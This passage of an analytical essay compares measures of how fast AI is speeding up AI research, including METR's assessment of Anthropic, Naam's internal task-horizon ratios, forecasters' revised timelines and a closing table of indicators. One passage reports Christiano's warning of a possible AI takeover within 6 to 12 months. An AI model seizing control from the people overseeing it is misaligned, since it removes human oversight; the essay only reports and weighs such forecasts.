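The best model's benchmark-based horizon was 26.7 hours, so the ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam concludes that benchmark-based charts badly mislead people about both what AI can do now and how fast it will improve.

The gap depends partly on which models he compares. It is about four times as large when he uses the best model in the world instead of the companies' own models. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are therefore better measures of the difference between benchmarks and real work.

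#### How much of the gap is real

One of the three objections Naam lists from critics is that the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert into task horizons. But his conclusion doesn't rest on that conversion alone, because the *AI 2027* scenario gives similarly large gaps. Neither comparison uses horizons that METR measured directly, so a better test would run the same models on METR's tasks and on a sample of real work.

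Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. METR's assessment gives some support to the idea that Anthropic has sped up more than others, but it doesn't include a task horizon for the company's own research. Naam says that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and calls its redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. Until Anthropic publishes comparable figures, the objection may be right but remains untested.

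The most important objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to test an idea that can't work, or give it instructions that nobody could follow. This would affect the 80% horizon far more than the 50% one:

1. Suppose an agent's odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. Its 80% horizon is then a quarter of its 50% horizon.
2. Now suppose that 15% of tasks are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones, which means odds of 16 to 1.
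3. It reaches those odds only on tasks one-sixteenth as long as its original 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon has therefore become four times shorter.
4. To succeed at half of all tasks, it has to complete 59% of the possible ones, so its 50% horizon falls by only about 30%.

If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon at all, however capable it was.

OpenAI's figures fit this pattern. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, about ten times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes. In the example, the ratio would be about 11 if 15% of tasks were impossible, compared with 4 if all were possible. But the ratio would also be high if tasks of the same length varied a lot in difficulty, so a high ratio doesn't prove that many tasks are impossible.

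The units may differ too. METR's human times come from people new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers presumably judge tasks by how long they would take someone who knows the code. If newcomers take three times as long, and impossible tasks make the 80% horizon four times shorter, the two effects together would shrink the gap for OpenAI by a factor of 12, from 33-fold to less than threefold. Both factors are invented, but they show how much of the gap could come from the two horizons measuring different things.

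Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. A constant error in the units can't explain the slow growth, but a change in the tasks could. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If the tasks also became vaguer or riskier, the success rate could stay low while the agents improved. OpenAI could test this by giving each new model the same set of past research tasks.

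METR's estimate could be correct even if Naam is right about task horizons. He shows that AI is far less reliable on real work than benchmarks suggest, while METR estimates how much faster benchmark performance is improving. A laboratory could also benefit a great deal from agents that fail half the time if their work is quick to check. Naam's evidence is a bigger problem for forecasts that assume AI can do a year of real work as soon as its benchmark horizon reaches a year.

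Google's own assessment in October was more cautious than METR's assessment of Anthropic. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on that model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It said that some parts of the work were becoming automated but that people remained involved. METR also found that people remained essential at Anthropic. The two assessments could disagree on acceleration because Google is behind Anthropic, because testing the whole research process is stricter than testing benchmark scores, or because one of the companies is wrong about itself.

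### How forecasters updated

Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She estimated the labour speed-up behind the doubled pace at a factor of perhaps 10, above her starting range of 4 to 9, because the pace had already been high for several months. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12.

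The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it seems. Greenblatt's formula, for instance, converts a labour speed-up of 12 into a pace of about 3, which would make the staff's figure look too high. METR had also judged an earlier staff survey to be weak evidence.

Cotra also estimated that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. She called this a naive extrapolation, so it may not be the date she considers most likely. She concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its policy threshold, while METR said only that this was plausible for the July models.

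In his April post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt said that a labour speed-up of 4 would change his mind. According to Mowshowitz, he expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If AI is now speeding up progress by 1.7 times, his formula implies a labour speed-up of about 3.7, almost the level he had named. Stating the condition beforehand makes the evidence harder to dismiss or exaggerate.

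#### The AI Futures Project

The figure of 1.7 comes from Lifland and colleagues, who derived it from METR's estimates. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in the AECI result and adding it to the normal pace of 1 gives nearly the same number. An AI-driven acceleration this large would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive:

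| Method | Estimated date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Keep only the simulations in their model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's research contribution per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
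| Extend the labour speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods share much of their evidence. They depend heavily on METR's estimate or Anthropic's data, so an error in either could move several dates at once. If Anthropic's pace came from a late version of OpenAI's jump, most of these dates would be too early.

The earliest date also depends on a model that did not predict the evidence. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Someone who fully trusted that model could raise the probability to 50% only if METR's findings were at least 24 times as likely under a speed-up that large as under a smaller one. If they find the evidence weaker than that, they should consider a smaller speed-up more likely. Anyone who does accept the evidence should ask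 what was wrong with the model before using it to forecast SAR. The group looked for mistakes but could not reach a strong conclusion.

This was a change of mind about the facts, because the group was forecasting the same milestone, SAR, in both August and November.

#### Christiano, Mowshowitz and the sceptics

In 2018, Christiano argued for "slow" takeoff, a label that described the path of world output. Mowshowitz now reports that Christiano sees a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until safety and security are much better. This warning is about AI seizing control, so it doesn't necessarily reverse his earlier position. His views on timing may well have changed, but the two statements don't show by how much. US output grew by only about 2% over the past year, so an economic transformation that began next year would be a fast takeoff by his 2018 test.

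Mowshowitz himself changed his views only slightly. He had already taken the companies' statements about their internal progress seriously, and he wonders why other people needed METR to confirm them. The size of someone's update is therefore not a reliable measure of how strong the evidence is. A person who already believed Anthropic's September estimate of at least 1.5 had much less to learn from METR than one who expected 1.2.

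The sceptics disagree with the faster forecasts for different reasons. nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic sped up but doubts that AI was the cause, which is a dispute about facts. Naam uses a different measure, success on real work at 80% reliability, and also makes the factual claim that this measure is improving more slowly than forecasters expected. Data on later models could settle much of the first dispute. Settling the second would also require companies to publish results for comparable tasks.

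### The measures side by side

The table gives the latest values as of early December 2026. "Acceleration" means a quantity is growing faster than it did in its own baseline period.

| Measure | Latest value | What it tracks | Main weakness | Acceleration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | Pace of 1.9 | Benchmark scores at one company, including unreleased models | Saturated benchmarks, and sensitive to method | Yes, but the cause is disputed |
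| AECI, all developers | Pace of 1.4 | Benchmark scores across companies | Companies may tune models to benchmarks differently | Yes, but less |
| METR's judgement | Pace of about 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising | Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks | Most of the key evidence is redacted | Yes |
| AI-driven pace (Lifland and colleagues) | 1.7 | The part of Anthropic's acceleration due to AI | Depends on METR's guess of about 80% | Yes, if that guess is right |
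| METR's 50% time horizon | Doubles every 3.6 months | Length of mostly checkable tasks | Few tasks need judgement, and most human times are estimates | Yes compared with 2019–2025, unclear within 2026 |
| OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours | 46% | Research tasks that staff give to agents | The mix of tasks can change | One value can't show it |
| Internal 80% horizons, from Naam's ratios | About 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google | Reliability on real work | Very sensitive to impossible tasks | Not shown; OpenAI's grew more slowly than forecasts predicted |
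| Anthropic staff's own estimates | About 12 times | Labour speed-up | People judge their own speed poorly | Yes, but weak evidence |
| Code per engineer at Anthropic | 8 times the 2024 level | Amount of code | Almost certainly overstates productivity | Yes for code, unclear for research |
| Google's assessment | No significant end-to-end acceleration | The whole research process at Google | The company is judging itself | No |
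| US economic output | Up 2.2% over the year to September | The wider economy | Responds late to new technology | No |
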